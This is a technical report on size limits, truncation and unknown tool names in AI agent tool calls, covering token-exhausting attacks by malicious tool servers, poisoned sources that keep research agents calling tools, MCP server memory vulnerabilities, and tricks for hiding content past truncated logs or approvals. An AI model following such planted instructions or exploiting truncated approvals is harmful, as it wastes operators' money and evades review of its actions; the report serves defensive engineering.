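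The gap is much smaller in dollars. At Claude Opus 5.5's output price, the 57,255 to 90,298 tokens from the useless lists would cost between $1.15 and $1.81. Clawdrain's most expensive run cost at most $1.01. The comparison is rough because the models and their prices differ and the first estimate leaves out input tokens.

Even within one study, a model with a higher factor can have a smaller increase in cost. In Clawdrain's largest setting, Gemini had the highest factor, but the attack added only about $0.27 to the cost of a request, compared with about $0.82 for Claude.

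### Newer models and real attacks

None of these three experiments tested the most capable current models. The useless-list experiment used older models with an output cap of 16,384 tokens, and AgentDoS used GPT-4.1. At GPT-6 Astra's cap of 128,000 tokens, six full responses would total 768,000 tokens and cost $38.40 in output alone. It isn't clear whether a current model would write such lists. It might refuse, or write a script instead as Gemini and DeepSeek did.

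Newer models are less likely to change the AgentDoS results, because the flaws are in the software around the model. For example, an agent that never deletes its downloads has the same problem whichever model it uses.

Evidence from production systems is also limited. Clawdrain used real billing, but it tested only one agent framework, on installations the researchers controlled. Luo and colleagues tested real agent software, but only in local containers.

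In July 2026, IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat* reported that the security company Bitsight had seen no confirmed case of "token torching", its name for using malicious prompts to exhaust a company's tokens. A Bitsight researcher had found 275 results on the deep and dark web in which people discussed such attacks or claimed to have carried them out, but she saw no proof.

In September, Forcepoint, another security company, simulated an attack in which a poisoned source keeps giving a research agent more topics to investigate. The agent made 500 tool calls without safeguards and one with them, according to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*. The researchers had chosen to stop the simulation at 500 calls, so the result doesn't measure how many calls a real attack would cause. Forcepoint said it hadn't yet seen this attack outside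 a simulation.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Bitsight warns that the requests can look harmless, and an operator with an unusually large bill may blame it on heavy use or a badly designed agent.

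## The case for fixed limits and rejection

The best evidence for fixed size limits comes from vulnerability reports about tool servers that had no limit, or had one that didn't work.

A hard limit is a fixed maximum above which software refuses input instead of shortening it. Security engineers and the maintainers of protocol libraries favour hard limits mainly because a server can refuse an oversized request before reading it, so the request can't fill memory, end up in a database or reappear in an error message. The server doesn't have to work out what the sender intended, so the same limit stops both an attacker and a buggy script. Developers can also test the limit easily by sending a request one byte too large.

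### CWE-770

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses covers missing limits in *CWE-770*, "allocation of resources without limits or throttling". The entry applies to products that allocate resources for someone "without imposing any intended restrictions on the size or number". Every machine has a physical limit, so the missing restriction is a lower limit that somebody chose. The weakness is common, with 4,298 vulnerabilities referring to it in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, part of a public vulnerability database.

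MITRE advises designers to specify a minimum and a maximum, decide what happens when a request reaches the limit, and build limits of scale into protocols. It also tells developers to repeat every client-side check on the server, because an attacker can remove the client's check. In an agent, the host is the client. Checking every argument protects the host, but the tool server still needs its own limit to guard against clients that connect to it directly.

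MITRE would also accept truncation in some cases. It advises developers to reject input that doesn't conform to the specification "or transform it into something that does".

### Two servers without a working limit

The MCP Ruby SDK is the official library for building MCP servers and clients in Ruby. Before version 0.23.0, its HTTP server read the whole request body into memory and parsed the JSON before checking the session. Mondoo's *GHSA-h669-8m4g-r2hc* explains that an attacker therefore needed neither a session nor a login to make the server load a large request.

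*CVE-2026-67432*, an analysis by the security company SecureLayer7, reports a test of the flaw in which a single 512 MB request raised a server process's memory use from 44 MB to 1.66 GB. SecureLayer7 describes this as amplification by a factor of about 37, relative to the idle process. That factor depends heavily on how much memory the process was already using. If the process had started at 440 MB, the same increase would have given a factor of less than 5.

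Memory grew by about 3.2 bytes for each byte of the request, which is a more useful figure for setting a limit. The server held the raw text while the parser built a second version of it as Ruby objects, and temporary buffers may account for the rest. The test request was essentially one long string. JSON with many small values can use more memory per byte because each value needs its own object, and the SDK also created a Ruby symbol for every key.

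The test put the oversized text in the request that opens a session, not in a tool call. Tool arguments arrive in the same kind of request body, so an oversized argument would have caused the same problem.

SecureLayer7 adds that a single request can kill a process with a 2 GB memory cap. The 512 MB test did not reach that cap, but a somewhat larger request would exceed it at the same ratio of memory use to request size.

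Version 0.23.0 of the MCP Ruby SDK refuses any request body over 4 MiB by default, before parsing it. At 3.2 bytes of memory per byte of input, a request at the limit adds about 13 MB. The same release fixed a related flaw in the SDK's local channel, where each message is a line of text. The SDK had not limited line length, so a program that never sent a line break could exhaust memory, according to *CVE-2026-63119* in OSV, an open vulnerability database. The SDK now rejects a line that reaches 4 MiB and closes the connection, which prevents it from treating the rest of the line as the next message.

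The second case involves mcp-framework, a library for building MCP servers in JavaScript and TypeScript, with about 60,000 downloads a week. Its configuration included a maximum message size of 4 MB, but the function that read request bodies never used it. Developers could set the maximum and still have no protection from oversized requests. Version 0.2.22 fixed the flaw (CVE-2026-39313).

OSV's *GHSA-353c-v8x9-v7c3* (2026) describes a test in which the reporter sent five 50 MB requests to the faulty function, and memory grew by 197, 183, 15, 14 and 65 MB. The report classes all five as successful reproductions, and they show that the function accepted requests more than ten times the configured maximum. They don't show a crash or a stable ratio between request size and memory growth. Two of the increases were smaller than the request, perhaps because the process reused memory it already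 had.

This case weakens the claim that hard limits are simple, since the developers had chosen a sensible limit and still had no protection. But a test with a request just over 4 MB would have exposed the mistake immediately, though reading the configuration would not have. MITRE suggests that automated tools may be able to detect settings that don't specify a maximum, but this configuration did specify one.

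### The order of checks

A server can check size at five points, and the cheapest checks come first.

An HTTP request usually declares the length of its body in the Content-Length header. The server can compare this length with its limit before reading the body, and refuse an oversized request with status code 413 (Content Too Large). The headers usually carry the sender's credentials too, so a server that requires a login can also check those before reading the body.

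HTTP also allows a body to arrive in pieces with no declared total length, so the server has to count the bytes as it reads them and stop once they exceed the limit. The mcp-framework report suggests a fix that does this and then closes the connection. If the server accepts compressed requests, it has to count the decompressed bytes, since a small compressed body can expand enormously.

Nesting depth needs a separate check during parsing. Many parsers use more stack for each level of nesting, so a small but deeply nested request can crash them. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-67432* reproduces the Ruby SDK's patch, which allows at most 64 levels.

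After parsing a request, the server can identify the tool and apply a separate maximum length to each field. A search query might need a few hundred characters, while a file's content might need a few hundred thousand.

A server needs a limit on the total size of a call as well as on each field, because 200 fields that are each within a 50 KB limit can still add up to 10 MB. By default, pmcp, an MCP library for Rust, rejects requests over 4 MB before parsing them and tool arguments over 1 MB before passing them to the tool.

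The server uses memory to read and parse the request body before it checks individual fields. Those checks protect the tool, the database and the logs, but protecting the parser requires a limit on the size of the whole body.

SecureLayer7 recommends setting a second limit on request body size in a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives requests and forwards them to the application. That limit would have protected mcp-framework users while the framework's own setting had no effect.

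### Characters, bytes and code points

"Length" can mean several different numbers for the same text.

| Text | Unicode code points | UTF-16 units | UTF-8 bytes | Characters when escaped in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (normally not escaped) |
| A common Chinese character | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| A basic emoji | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

JSON Schema's maxLength counts code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. JavaScript measures a string in UTF-16 units, while networks and disks usually carry UTF-8 bytes. JSON also allows a sender to write each UTF-16 unit as a six-character escape sequence, so an emoji can take up 12 characters.

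If a tool's schema sets maxLength to one million, a string of one million emoji passes the check. The string takes 4 MB as UTF-8, which fits in the Ruby SDK's limit of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes). If the sender's software escapes the emoji, the string takes 12 MB and exceeds the limit. The server would accept or refuse the same text depending on a formatting choice the user probably never sees.

The unit a size limit counts can depend on where the code checks it. The suggested fix for mcp-framework measures each piece of the body before converting it to text, so it counts bytes. If it measured the text after conversion, it would count UTF-16 units, and Chinese text could reach three times the intended number of bytes.

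Bytes are the right unit for protecting memory and storage, and tokens for controlling cost. The Ruby patch includes the unit in its option name, max_request_bytes, so mistakes are less likely than with a name like mcp-framework's maxMessageSize.

### Most providers don't enforce maxLength during generation

The ideal limit on a model-written argument would apply while the model is writing. Providers could do this with their existing structured-output modes, which restrict the tokens the model can choose at each step so that the output fits a schema. If a provider enforced maxLength this way, the model would have to end the string at the limit, and the developer wouldn't pay for a longer one.

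The major providers' documentation offers little support for this. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists maxLength as unsupported for both JSON output and strict tool use, the mode that guarantees that a tool call matches its schema. Requests that include it return an error. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries therefore remove the maximum from the schema and mention it in the field's description instead. Anthropic explains that some then check the finished response against the original schema, but by then the developer has paid for the tokens.

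OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists patterns and predefined formats, such as dates, as the supported string constraints. It doesn't list maxLength, which caps a string's length, and says maxLength is unsupported for fine-tuned models. dottxt, which sells a competing service, says in its *Provider Comparison* that OpenAI does support maxLength. A developer who needs this limit should test it by setting a low maximum and requesting a long answer.

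For Gemini, Google's *Structured outputs* lists only enumerated values and formats as constraints on strings. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says the service ignores unsupported fields in a schema. A developer who sets maxLength there gets neither an error nor a limit, as with the unused setting in mcp-framework. Amazon Bedrock doesn't support maxLength either, according to AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models*, and Databricks' *Structured outputs* says the company's model services don't enforce it.

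Providers offer partial substitutes. Anthropic supports simple patterns with a maximum number of repetitions but rejects complex patterns with large ranges, so a pattern could limit a ten-character product code but not a file. OpenAI and Google support a maximum number of items in a list. A maximum could have shortened the useless lists in the earlier experiment, but the malicious server's operator writes the schema and has no reason to include one.

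Enforcing a valid format doesn't prevent runaway output. In a 2024 comment quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that failures in modes that enforce a format are rarer but "more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. OpenAI's current guide warns that in JSON mode, a model may produce whitespace until it reaches the token limit if it isn't explicitly told to write JSON.

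A lower output cap acts during generation, but one low enough to limit a search query would also cut off a legitimate file. The host could instead count an argument's characters as they arrive and cancel the request once a field is too long. OpenAI makes this possible by letting applications process arguments while the model is still writing them. Cancelling saves money only if the provider then stops generating and charging.

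### Legitimate large files

The most obvious objection is that some users need to send large files. A 5 MB photograph, for example, wouldn't fit in a 4 MiB request, which can carry only about 3 MiB of binary data encoded as Base64 text, according to the comment in the Ruby patch.

Supporters of hard limits reply that a large file shouldn't be an argument at all. The user can upload it separately, and the agent can pass the tool a reference. The upload still needs a size limit, but the service can write the file to disk piece by piece instead of holding and parsing it all in memory. Somebody then has to store the file, control who can read it and delete it later.

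The agent can also write a long file in parts, each under the limit. An attacker could do the same, so the tool needs a maximum size for the finished file as well.

The objection matters less for text that the model writes itself. An argument of ordinary English at GPT-6 Astra's output cap is about 512 KB. The Ruby SDK's limit is eight times that size, and pmcp's limit on arguments is about twice that size, so neither would block a long report or program that the model wrote in one response, or do much to control the cost of such text.

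### Choosing a threshold

Critics can also object that any particular limit is arbitrary, and the popular 4 MB limit partly supports this. The comment in the Ruby patch says 4 MiB "comfortably fits a typical JSON-RPC request" (JSON-RPC is MCP's message format) and matches the TypeScript SDK's default, but it cites no measurements of real requests. pmcp's documentation says its defaults suit AWS Lambda, an Amazon hosting service. A server with different hardware or tools may need a different limit.

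Still, even an arbitrary limit puts a bound on the worst case, and a developer can calculate a better one from the available memory. Suppose a process has M megabytes of memory, uses B when idle, and handles up to C requests at once, each of which takes k times its own size. The largest safe limit is

L = (M − B) / (C × k).

If the Ruby server has 2,000 MB of memory, uses 44 MB when idle and handles 50 requests at once, a factor of 3.2 gives an L of about 12 MB. The default of 4 MiB is well below that. But about 145 simultaneous requests of 4 MiB would still use up the memory, so the developer also has to limit how many requests the server handles at once. The factor of 3.2 comes from one test with one kind of data, so developers should measure it for their own server.

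Small requests can also exhaust memory if the server never releases what it stores for each one. The Ruby SDK's sessions never expired by default, so an attacker could fill memory by opening one after another, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-67430*.

The formula gives the highest limit the server can handle. The developer can find out what users need by recording the size of each tool's arguments separately for a few weeks, without storing the content. Suppose the longest query to a search tool was 4 KB and the largest argument to a file-writing tool was 420 KB. Limits of 16 KB and 1 MB would leave room for unusual cases. A single 1 MB limit for both tools would allow a search query 250 times as long as the longest one recorded.

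Setting the limit above the largest legitimate argument avoids refusing legitimate calls, as long as the server can handle arguments of that size. A limit set at a high percentile, such as the size that 99.9% of calls stay below, would refuse 1,000 calls a month in a service that receives a million, and many of those could be legitimate. The developer has to check the largest recorded arguments first, because some may come from repetition loops or attacks. SentinelOne similarly advises operators to learn the normal range of request sizes and flag the outliers.

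If none of n independent recorded calls exceeded the limit, the true rate of legitimate calls over the limit is below 3/n, with about 95% confidence. For example, if none of 30,000 calls exceeded 1 MB, the developer could expect a 1 MB limit to refuse fewer than one legitimate call in 10,000. This holds only while future calls resemble past ones, so the developer should check again after adding a tool or changing to a model with a higher output cap. The developer can also test a new limit before enforcing it by logging the calls it would have refused.

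### Retries and error messages

Refusing an argument can increase resource use if the model writes it again. An argument at GPT-6 Astra's output cap costs $6.40 to write. If the host refuses it and the model makes three more attempts of the same length, the output costs $25.60 and the user still has no file. The refused arguments also stay in the transcript unless the host removes them, so the claim that refused input leaves no copies is true of a direct client's request but not necessarily of an argument that a model wrote.

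A good error message makes a useless retry less likely. It should include the name of the field, the limit with its unit, the size received and what to do instead. For example, a file-writing tool could return "content is 2,310,400 bytes; the limit is 1,048,576. Nothing was saved. Write the file in smaller parts." If the server stopped reading at the limit, it can't report the full size, only that the argument was too large. The host should also limit the number of retries, because the model may resend the same argument despite the message.

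When a structured response stops at the token limit, Anthropic suggests retrying with a higher one. This helps if the model was partway through a legitimate file, but a model in a repetition loop would just repeat itself for longer, which would increase the cost.

The message shouldn't include any of the refused text, even as a preview, and developers can't assume their libraries leave it out. Anthropic's Java library, for example, includes the full JSON response in the error when it can't convert the response to the expected type. Anthropic warns developers not to log that message directly if the response might contain sensitive information.

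Field names need the same care, because a direct client chooses the keys in its request as well as the values, and a key can be a megabyte long. The server should take the field's name from its own schema and describe any other field as unexpected.

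## The case for truncation, and where it fails

Refusing an oversized argument can leave the user with nothing while the model tries again. Truncation avoids this by cutting the value to a maximum length and continuing with what is left. It suits text that a person or a model will only read, but is dangerous when a tool will execute the value, because the shortened version may be a valid instruction with a different meaning.

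### Why developers truncate

The main advantage of truncation is that the run continues. Oracle A-Team, a group of Oracle engineers, describes a prototype that failed because it sent a model 1,245,073 tokens, mostly account records, when the limit was 272,000. The engineers added a step that keeps whole records until the next one would bring the total to 20,000 characters. They call this a stopgap and recommend requesting fewer fields or records where possible.

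Coding agents also seem to cope well with shortened results. *TurnCost* (2026) examined 600 recorded runs containing 56,164 tool results, of which 518 (fewer than 1%) had a truncation marker. In 468 cases the marker came with advice on how to get the missing text, and in only one of those did the agent end its run at the next step. However, the recordings leave out runs that reached their step limit, so they may miss agents that got stuck repeating steps after truncation removed something important.

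In monitoring, a shortened record is usually better than none, because someone investigating a runaway agent can still see which tool it called and when. Observe, a monitoring service, warns that values too large for its intake may go missing. New Relic, another monitoring service, cuts strings at 4,095 characters instead of dropping the data, and records an error so that the operator can fix the cause.

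This evidence concerns results and logs. The most similar kind of argument is a search query. If a model pastes a 20,000-character error report into a search tool, the first 1,000 characters may be enough to find the right page. If they aren't, the model gets poor results and can try a different query.

### What current tools keep

According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, if a successful command produces more than about 30,000 characters, Claude Code saves the output to a file and gives the model the file's path and a short preview from the start. If a failed command produces more than about 10,000 characters, the model gets no path, only an excerpt of about that length from the start and end of the text that Claude Code reads back.

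For its coding models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a limit of 10,000 tokens per tool result. A host can estimate the token count by dividing the number of bytes by four. When a result is longer than the limit, the host keeps the start and the end, gives each half of the limit, and puts a marker between them with the number of tokens removed. OpenAI recommends this format because it resembles the one used in the model's training.

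OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, previously had a tighter limit. Kellogg (2025), in *codex truncated tool calls*, shared a complaint by the developer Mario Zechner that Codex cut any result over 256 lines or 10 KB, so the model received only the first and last 128 lines. The newer limit of 10,000 tokens is about 40 KB.

A proposed change to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, also keeps the beginning and end of long output. It truncates text from an MCP tool that exceeds 40,000 characters and saves the full output to a file.

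In tracing, OpenTelemetry requires only that a shortened string be no longer than the operator's limit, but libraries generally keep the start.

| System | Limit | What the reader gets | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | Short preview from the start | In a file, up to 64 MiB |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | Both ends of the text it reads back | No path given |
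| OpenAI's recommendation | 10,000 tokens | Start and end | Not included |
| Gemini CLI, proposed change | 40,000 characters | Start and end | In a file |
| OpenTelemetry | None by default | Usually the start | Not included |

Which part to keep depends on the text. Vercel, a web-hosting company, advises developers to keep the last 5,000 characters of a command's output because errors usually appear at the end. For files, it recommends returning up to 500 lines at a time and letting the model request more. *Dr-DCI* (2026), a system for searching large document collections, keeps the last 2,000 lines or 10 KB of command output, whichever limit it reaches first.

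### A deletion that loses its condition

All of these systems shorten a copy that somebody will read, and the original may still exist elsewhere. Trigger.dev's dashboard, for example, shows shortened values, while its telemetry system stores up to 128 KB of each value by default (*Increased OTel attribute limits*). Shortening an argument before a tool runs is much riskier.

Suppose an agent has a tool that runs database commands, and the host cuts the tool's argument to 2,000 characters. The user asks the agent to delete customers who have closed their accounts and have a zero balance. The model writes a long comment explaining its choice, followed by this command:

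`DELETE FROM customers WHERE status = 'closed' AND balance = 0`

If the comment takes up 1,979 characters, the cut falls just after "customers". What remains is a complete command with no condition, so the database deletes every row. In a table of 40,000 customers, the possible outcomes might be:

| Where the cut falls | What the database deletes | Rows deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No cut | Closed accounts with a zero balance | 300 |
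| After `'closed'` | All closed accounts | 420 |
| After `customers` | Every customer | 40,000 |

The command is 61 characters long, so a cut can fall in 60 places. In PostgreSQL, 52 of these cuts cause an error, assuming no table or column has one of the shortened names. The other eight delete too much, and six of them delete every row because PostgreSQL reads a fragment such as `WHER` as an alias for the table.

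In MySQL, a truncated command can do the opposite of what the user asked. If truncation removes only `= 0`, the condition ends in `AND balance`, which MySQL treats as true for any nonzero balance. The command then deletes the 120 closed accounts that still have a balance and keeps the 300 that the user wanted to delete.

A schema check wouldn't catch any of this, because the shortened argument is still a string of permitted length. The transcript also keeps the model's original command, so if the tool reports success, the transcript shows no sign of a problem. A row count in the result would be a clue, but it would arrive only after the rows had been deleted.

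Claude Code once had a related problem with its own settings, though no length limit was involved. Anthropic's *Environment variables* explains that versions before 2.1.211 could read a timeout of `1e6` (one million) as 1. The program apparently stopped reading after the first digit, and it gave no error because 1 is a valid number.

Some tools can detect a truncated argument. Claude Code's edit tool takes a piece of existing text and its replacement, and by default it rejects the edit unless the existing text appears exactly once in the file. Truncating the existing text makes it more likely to match in several places, which triggers a rejection. But if the truncated text still matches only once, the tool replaces that part and leaves the rest of the old text in the file.

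A database tool could similarly refuse any deletion that doesn't specify a condition. That would stop an agent from deleting all 40,000 rows, but not from deleting all 420 closed accounts.

### Truncation that comes too late

Truncation protects memory only if the software limits the data as it arrives. *agent: Truncate bash tool output*, a code change to the Zed editor's assistant, checks the length of a tool result that is already in memory and then copies the first part. This reduces what the model reads, but the program briefly holds both the full result and the copy.

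*Bash tool runtime*, the documentation for another coding agent, describes a safer design in which the agent keeps only the latest 50 KB of a command's output in memory, counts the total size as output arrives and can write the full output to a file. When a client sends a request directly, checking its size before reading it also protects memory, without needing a file.

Writing everything to a file can exhaust disk space instead. Claude Code stops a command once its output passes 5 GB, so two commands just under that limit could fill a 10 GB disk.

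Truncating a tool argument doesn't shorten the transcript. If the host passes only the first 1,000 characters to the tool, the model still processes the whole argument again on each later call, and any trace or database that saved the argument before the cut keeps the full text.

### Broken formats and hidden text

Truncating JSON usually leaves text that a program can't parse, though a model can often still make sense of it. The manual for ToolRegistry, a library for managing tools, warns that truncated results from the library may no longer parse.

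Oracle's engineers avoid this by keeping whole records, but this can lose a lot of data. If nearly all of the 1,245,073 tokens came from a full page of 500 accounts, each account averaged about 10,000 characters, and a limit of 20,000 characters would keep only about two of them. If the first record alone exceeded the limit, the code would return an empty list, which a model could easily take to mean that no accounts matched. The engineers advise developers to tell the user whenever the results are incomplete.

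A cut can also split a character. Three basic emoji take 12 bytes in UTF-8, so a 10-byte limit keeps two emoji and half of the third. OpenTelemetry's rules set limits in characters, but its Go library counted bytes until MrAlias (2024) corrected it. Even a limit counted in code points can split a flag emoji, which consists of two code points. Gemini CLI's proposed change uses JavaScript's text segmenter to keep such characters whole.

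Truncation also changes a value's checksum, a short code that software calculates from data to detect changes. If the host calculates the checksum from the full argument, the tool can detect a later cut and refuse to run. The tool can't detect the cut if the host calculates the checksum afterward, because it then matches the shortened text. Software that uses checksums to find duplicates can also mistake two different long documents for the same one if they share an opening and become identical once shortened.

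An attacker who knows the truncation limit can choose what a reader won't see. If a log keeps only the start of an argument, the attacker can put harmless filler first and the important part after it. If the log keeps both the start and the end, the attacker can put the important part in the middle.

Truncation is most dangerous when a safety filter or a user approves a tool call after seeing only a shortened copy, and the tool then runs the full value. The filter has to check everything the tool will execute. An approval screen can show a preview, but the user needs a way to open the rest. If a value is too long to check, the host should refuse it.

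### When the output cap cuts an argument short

The provider's output cap can also truncate an argument. When the model reaches the cap, the provider returns the output so far, which may end partway through a tool call. The host therefore has to check the stop reason, a field in the response that records why the model stopped.

In Anthropic's format, a stop reason of `tool_use` means the model stopped to call a tool, while `max_tokens` means it reached the output limit set in the request. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to retry with a higher limit if the response ends in an incomplete tool call. A host that has already requested the model's maximum can't raise the limit, so the model has to split the work into smaller calls.

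Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes another signal, `model_context_window_exceeded`, for a response that fills the context window before it reaches the output limit. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and the transcript takes up 190,000, the model can write at most 10,000 more, even if its output cap is 64,000. Raising the cap wouldn't help, so the host has to shorten the transcript. A host that checks only for `max_tokens` would miss this case.

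The host should check the stop reason before it uses the arguments, because the JSON can be valid even if the model didn't finish. Some libraries repair incomplete JSON by closing any open strings and brackets. This is useful for showing a user a file while the model is still writing it, but running a tool on the repaired version can destroy data.

Suppose a model is rewriting a 3,000-line file and reaches the output cap at line 2,100. The JSON stops in the middle of a line, without its closing quotation mark and bracket, and the library adds them. The call now has a path and some content, so it passes the schema check. The tool replaces the file with its first 2,100 lines, losing the last 900, and reports success.

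Whether the schema check catches the truncation can depend on field order. If the model writes the content before the path, the repaired call has no path and fails the check. But the check doesn't catch a missing optional field. For example, a deletion tool might have an optional dry-run setting that prevents any changes. If that setting comes last and the cap cuts it off, the tool deletes the data.

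A response may also contain several tool calls, such as one that deletes the old version of a file followed by one that writes the new version. If the cap interrupts the second call, the first is still complete and valid, so a host that runs every call it can parse would delete the old file and write nothing in its place. When a response stops early, the safest rule is to run none of its calls.

Failing safely can waste tokens, as DeerFlow's failed writes showed, but that is better than saving half a web page as if it were finished.

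An early stop can also lose useful work. In *CLAUDE_CODE_MAX_OUTPUT_TOKENS limit reached*, a user describes an agent that reached a 32,000-token cap while dividing a project into tasks. The agent couldn't resume and lost everything it had written. The user asked for a way to find the incomplete output so the next attempt could use it. A host could save such output as a draft, separate from the real file, and let the model continue from there.

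### Do markers and saved copies solve the problem?

A notice that text has been cut can answer many of these objections. OpenAI's developers added one to Codex's tool results in August 2025 to avoid confusing the model with incomplete output, according to the change history in *codex-rs* (2025).

Truncation markers seem to work better when they explain how to get the missing text. In *TurnCost*, agents narrowed their request 76.9% of the time after a marker with such instructions, and 44.0% of the time after a marker alone. None repeated the same command. The difference may have other causes, since only 50 results had a marker alone and the markers weren't randomly assigned. The recordings also don't show whether the agents recovered the right text.

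A truncation marker helps only if the model or tool receiving the text can recognize it. A model can treat it as a warning, but a file-writing tool would save it as part of the file. A malicious document can also contain a fake marker or falsely claim to be complete. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, puts the page number, the total number of pages and whether more text exists in separate fields of each response. The host can rely on those fields instead of searching the text for a marker.

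Giving the original length helps the model judge how much is missing. "Showing 2 of 500 accounts" makes it clear that the model shouldn't use the list to calculate a total. A tool can also compare an argument's original length with the length it received and refuse to run if they differ, though this turns truncation back into rejection.

Saving the full text keeps it available, but the model may never look at it. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) studied logs from software that connects coding agents to services such as issue trackers. Many results were too long. For example, 28% of calls that fetched proposed code changes returned more than 8,000 tokens. They found no case of an agent requesting the second part of a shortened result.

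*TurnCost* found that agents often narrow their request, which doesn't necessarily contradict this. An agent can search again with more specific terms without asking for the next page of the original result. The agents and tools also differed, and Petrova and colleagues' finding comes from a single deployment that nobody else has verified. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will read a saved file just because it has the path.

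Petrova and colleagues also tested whether the order of items within the first part matters. They gave five models lists of file names and asked which file contained the code for a reported problem. A better ranking put the right file first in 70% to 72% of the lists, up from 50%, but no model's accuracy changed significantly. This suggests that software choosing what to keep should prioritize including the right item over putting it first.

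Saved copies also take up space. A thousand outputs saved at Claude Code's limit of 64 MiB each would need about 67 GB. The operator needs a limit on the total size and a date for deleting old copies. An output can also exceed the 64 MiB limit, so the saved file may be incomplete.

Another possible rule is to limit truncation to read-only tools. This would prevent the deletion in the example, but a truncated query could still disclose confidential data. Suppose a company keeps several clients' records in one table, and a query ends with a condition that selects one client. If truncation removes that condition, the query returns every client's records to the agent.

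A truncated read can also lead to a harmful write. If a model reads only the first 500 lines of an 800-line file and then rewrites the whole file, it may delete the other 300. Claude Code doesn't count a partial read when it checks whether the model has read a file before editing it. Newer models can often edit a file without reading it first, but the edit tool changes only the text it matches, so the unread lines normally stay the same.

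### Conditions for safe truncation

Truncation is safe for a copy that a person or a model will only read, if the software meets these conditions:

- The tool runs the complete argument or doesn't run at all.
- No filter, user or other program approves an action on the basis of the shortened copy alone.
- The reader can see that text is missing, how much there was originally and how to get the rest, if anyone has kept it.
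- The software cuts between whole characters, and between whole records if another program has to parse the result.
- If the aim is to protect memory or storage, the software limits the data as it arrives and also limits any saved copies.

The developer can make an exception to the first condition by designing a field to accept shortened text. For example, a tool that searches public web pages by meaning could use the first 1,000 characters of a long description. The worst likely outcome is poor results, and the tool can return the text it searched for so the model can correct it. Database commands, file contents and payment instructions don't qualify, because the tool would act on the shortened version before anyone could correct it.

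## What to do with an unknown tool name

The model writes a tool's name as text, like the arguments, so the name may not match any tool the host has registered. The host can't run such a call, but it may still store the name and arguments, repeat them in an error message and send them back to the model. The host should usually look up the name before doing anything else with the call and, if the name is unknown, return a short error that doesn't repeat it.

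### Why models call tools that don't exist

Sometimes a model invents a tool because it has none that fits the task. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests for this with questions that each require one of 296 tools. The model gets either no tools or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question. It may then make up a function for the missing tool and its output.

A model can also invent a tool name after a real call fails. In *Hallucinated tool request throws GroqException if in message history*, a developer describes giving a small Llama model a single weather tool. When the tool returned an error, the model called `brave_search`, which didn't exist.

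In other cases the model means a real tool but gets the name slightly wrong, such as `read_files` instead of `read_file`. A name check catches this mistake, but not when the model picks the wrong tool from the list, which *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a separate kind of error.

The tool may also have existed earlier in the run. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and the AI SDK, Vercel's library for building agents, lets developers change which tools are available at each step. Narrative, a data company, lists two other causes in its documentation: an outdated configuration, and a group of servers where only some have the tool. In the second case, the same call might fail once and then succeed.

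An attacker can put instructions in a web page or email telling the model to call a tool by name. A direct client can send any tool name.

### How often it happens

Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave each of ten models 60 prompts meant to provoke invalid calls. Each model received the prompts twice, once with an interface that enforced the tools' schemas and once with an interface that described the tools in the prompt and asked for a call in plain JSON.

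The models named a nonexistent tool 3 times in 600 attempts with enforcement and 34 times without it. All three cases with enforcement came from Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, two of the smallest models. The models made no call in about a third of the attempts with enforcement, but this explains little of the difference, because the rate among attempts that produced a call was still below 1%, compared with about 6% in plain JSON.

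A larger model didn't solve the problem. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, also invented tools in plain JSON, including one called `wipe_disk`.

These figures don't show how often models invent names in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to cause errors. They come from a single author and an artificial set of tools. The count may also be too low, because Iyer checked names against a registry of 100 tools but showed the models only ten. An invented name that matched one of the other 90 wouldn't count as nonexistent.

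### The name is free text until the host checks it

The current MCP specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require tool names of 1 to 128 characters that use only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. The protocol's Python library has a function that checks a name against this recommendation, but it only returns a verdict and a list of warnings (Model Context Protocol, *tool_name_validation*), so the calling code still has to refuse the name.

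The name field of an incoming call can contain any string. Unless the provider restricts the names a model can write, a name can be as long as the model's output cap allows. A client that sends calls directly, without a model, has no such cap. The name isn't an argument, so a limit on argument length doesn't apply to it.

Many hosts copy the unknown name into an error message. MCP's example of an unknown-tool error repeats the name, and according to *AI_NoSuchToolError*, the AI SDK generates its message from the unknown name and the list of available tools. An overlong name then appears in the transcript twice, in the tool call and in the error, and the model rereads both copies each time it runs again.

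A call to an unknown tool may also contain large arguments. Version 6 of the AI SDK looks up the tool's name before it validates the arguments, but if the lookup fails, it still parses the arguments and keeps them with the name in a record marked invalid. A half-megabyte file sent to a nonexistent tool therefore stays in memory, and a host that saves these records will save the file too.

If the host writes the name to a plain-text log without escaping it, a line break in the name can also create what looks like a new log entry. An operator who wants to investigate unknown names can log the first 64 characters of each name in escaped form, along with its original length.

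### How short names can overload a metrics system

Operators often count tool calls with a metrics system, which stores labeled numbers over time. A label might hold the tool's name or the machine that ran the call. The system usually keeps a separate record, called a time series, for every combination of label values it receives.

With 20 tools, 3 possible outcomes and 10 machines, there are at most 600 series. But if the host uses whatever name the model wrote as the label, 10,000 invented names would create at least 10,000 more, each of which might count a single call. The system needs memory or disk space for every series and may keep them for weeks.

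Limiting the length of names doesn't prevent this, because even eight lowercase letters allow about 209 billion names, and a script can send a new one with every request. The fix is to give all unregistered names the same label, such as "unknown". The metric then has one extra value however many names arrive, and the operator can still look up individual names in the log.

### Rejecting the call before handling its arguments

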